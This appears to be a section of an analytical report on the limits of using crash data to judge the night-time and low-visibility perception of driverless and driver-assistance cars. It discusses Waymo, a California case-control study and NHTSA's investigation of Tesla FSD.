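A taxi fleet might well do half its winter driving after dark, because people go out in the evening, but nobody outside the company can check. The human data has a similar gap. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust its benchmark for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive more at night than average drivers do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates the company's advantage.

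Comparing Waymo's crash rates by night and by day would not require data on human drivers. The federal reports already give the lighting for its crashes, and Waymo knows when its cars drive. If it published its miles by hour, researchers could fill in the missing row of the table. They still could not say much about cyclists, because there were only 9 cyclist crashes. If, for example, 30% of the miles and 5 of those crashes were in the dark, the cyclist crash rate would be 2.9 times as high at night as by day, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to about 15.

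Researchers cannot calculate even an overall crash rate for other companies, because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS criticises the federal system because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 50 of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, but they could not calculate its crash rate without its mileage.

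The crash reports also take a lot of work to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and contractors file duplicates. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions and the whole of some. The researchers say reading them by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a person was supervising. Those figures would not give a crash rate for night driving unless regulators also asked for mileage by lighting or time of day.

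### The study of dawn and dusk

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, report a large effect of lighting at dawn and dusk rather than at night. They matched each of 548 California crashes of vehicles with an ADS to five crashes of human-driven vehicles on the same type of road and within 5 miles, and also controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each circumstance distinguished the ADS crashes from the human-driven ones.

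Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles crash more often than human-driven ones at dawn or dusk and when turning. The odds ratio between automated and human-driven vehicles was 5.25 for dawn or dusk, with a 95% interval of 2.55 to 10.79, and 1.99 for turning. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt poorly to changing light.

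The conclusion does not follow from the odds ratio, because the study compares crashes with other crashes, not with the amount of driving. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, 0.2 of them at dawn or dusk, and automated vehicles have 1 crash per million miles, 0.1 of them at dawn or dusk. The odds are 0.1/0.9 for the automated vehicles and 0.2/3.8 for the human drivers, so the odds ratio is 2.1, even though the automated vehicles crash half as often at dawn and dusk. A high ratio can mean only that automated vehicles improve on human drivers less at dawn and dusk than in daylight.

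Abdel-Aty and Ding chose this design because they thought the two groups' exposure was too unbalanced to compare them directly. Reporting rules also differ. Based on the counts in their supplement, California's automated vehicles had about 25 crashes per million miles in 2022, while human drivers had about 0.5 in 2019. The automated-vehicle figure includes minor scrapes, but the human-driver figure includes only crashes with deaths or injuries.

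The raw data also show the opposite pattern. Abdel-Aty and Ding list 2.55% of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes, or about 14, as happening at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the roughly 35,000 human-driver crashes from which they drew their matches. Without matching, the odds ratio would be about 0.5. Leaving aside the model's other variables, a ratio of 5.25 would require only about 0.5% of the matched human-driver crashes to have happened at dawn or dusk. Matching can change a comparison that much, but a tenfold reversal based on 14 crashes needs a better explanation than the study provides.

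Matching by time of day makes the ratio even harder to interpret. Two crashes at 6 p.m. in the same place differ in lighting mainly because they happened in different seasons, so the result may partly reflect the months in which companies tested their vehicles.

The data also do not show that perception caused the twilight crashes. Nearly half of the 548 crashes were rear-end collisions, and in the wider dataset human-driven vehicles rear-ended automated ones almost four times as often as the reverse. That dataset also includes crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle, and Abdel-Aty and Ding do not mention removing these before matching.

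Abdel-Aty and Ding found no excess of automated vehicle crashes in full darkness. About 22% of the automated vehicles' crashes were in the dark, compared with 28% of the human drivers' crashes, the reverse of the pattern Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo. This may be because test fleets with staff on board drove mostly in working hours, while taxis run through the evening. Abdel-Aty and Ding also put pedestrians and cyclists in a single category, so their results cannot be used to assess cyclists separately.

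### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In the United States, NHTSA is investigating crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which perceives the road only with cameras. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in low visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The investigation is based on nine crashes, including one in November 2023 that killed a pedestrian. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying Reuters, mentions six more that may be related.

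NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns glare, fog and airborne dust rather than darkness itself. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain. The investigation is therefore not evidence that FSD fails to detect people at night, although glare from oncoming headlamps could fall within the definition.

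NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can recognise that its own view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time. A detector cannot do this by itself. If fog hides the car ahead, the detector may return no box for it, and without a box there is no low confidence score to act as a warning. The path-planning software then receives the same input as it would for an empty road. Detecting the fog requires a separate check on the whole image, like the one SMIRK's developers tried.

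Tesla introduced such a check when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system did not recognise the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. In other crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's records, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 60 mph, a warning one second before impact leaves about 27 metres, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 40 metres before braking.

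Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a newer method of reading the camera sensors eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which vehicles had it.

The count of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. This is another case of the unlabelled-slice problem, because a search for crashes in glare will miss some if nobody has recorded which crashes happened in glare.

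In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for information that would help fill these gaps. It requests Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode and the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show far more about perception than nine crashes can. However, the listed conditions do not include darkness, and the mileage request does not separate good visibility from bad.

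### Why a crash record is a weak test of perception

A missed cyclist leads to a crash only if several other things also go wrong. Suppose a fleet meets cyclists in the dark 1,000 times in situations that would end in a collision if nobody reacted. Its detector fails to detect the cyclist in time in 50 of them. In 45 of those, the cyclist swerves or another safeguard, such as automatic emergency braking, stops the car, so five collisions remain. A second fleet has the same number of encounters and its detector misses 100 cyclists, but swerving or another safeguard prevents a collision in 95 of those cases. It also has five collisions, so the crash record doesn't show that its detector is worse.

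Crashes also happen when detection works but later stages fail, as in Tempe. In ordinary driving during a road test in Belgium in November 2026, FSD behaved courteously towards cyclists but also overtook unlawfully. The courteous behaviour suggests that it had detected the cyclists, so the unlawful overtaking was probably a similar later-stage failure, either in planning or in its handling of traffic law. A crash record would include neither behaviour unless someone was hurt.

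Other road users cause many of the recorded crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 20 reportable collisions between any company's automated vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists, scooter users or motorcyclists. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three. Five of the 20 collisions involved cyclists. The automated vehicle struck the cyclist in one of these, but the researchers judged it to be the main or possibly the main contributor in three. Excluding every crash in which the cyclist ran into the car would therefore remove some in which the car was at fault.

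Even with perfect information about fault, there would be too few crashes to show whether Waymo's cars injure cyclists at a higher rate in the dark. If the cars drove a quarter of their miles in the dark and injured cyclists at twice the daytime rate on those miles, researchers would need about 70 cyclist injury crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. At the current rate of 9 in 271.3 million miles, that would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo changes its software and hardware over time and pools the crashes from all versions, so the result would describe a mixture of detectors, many no longer in use.
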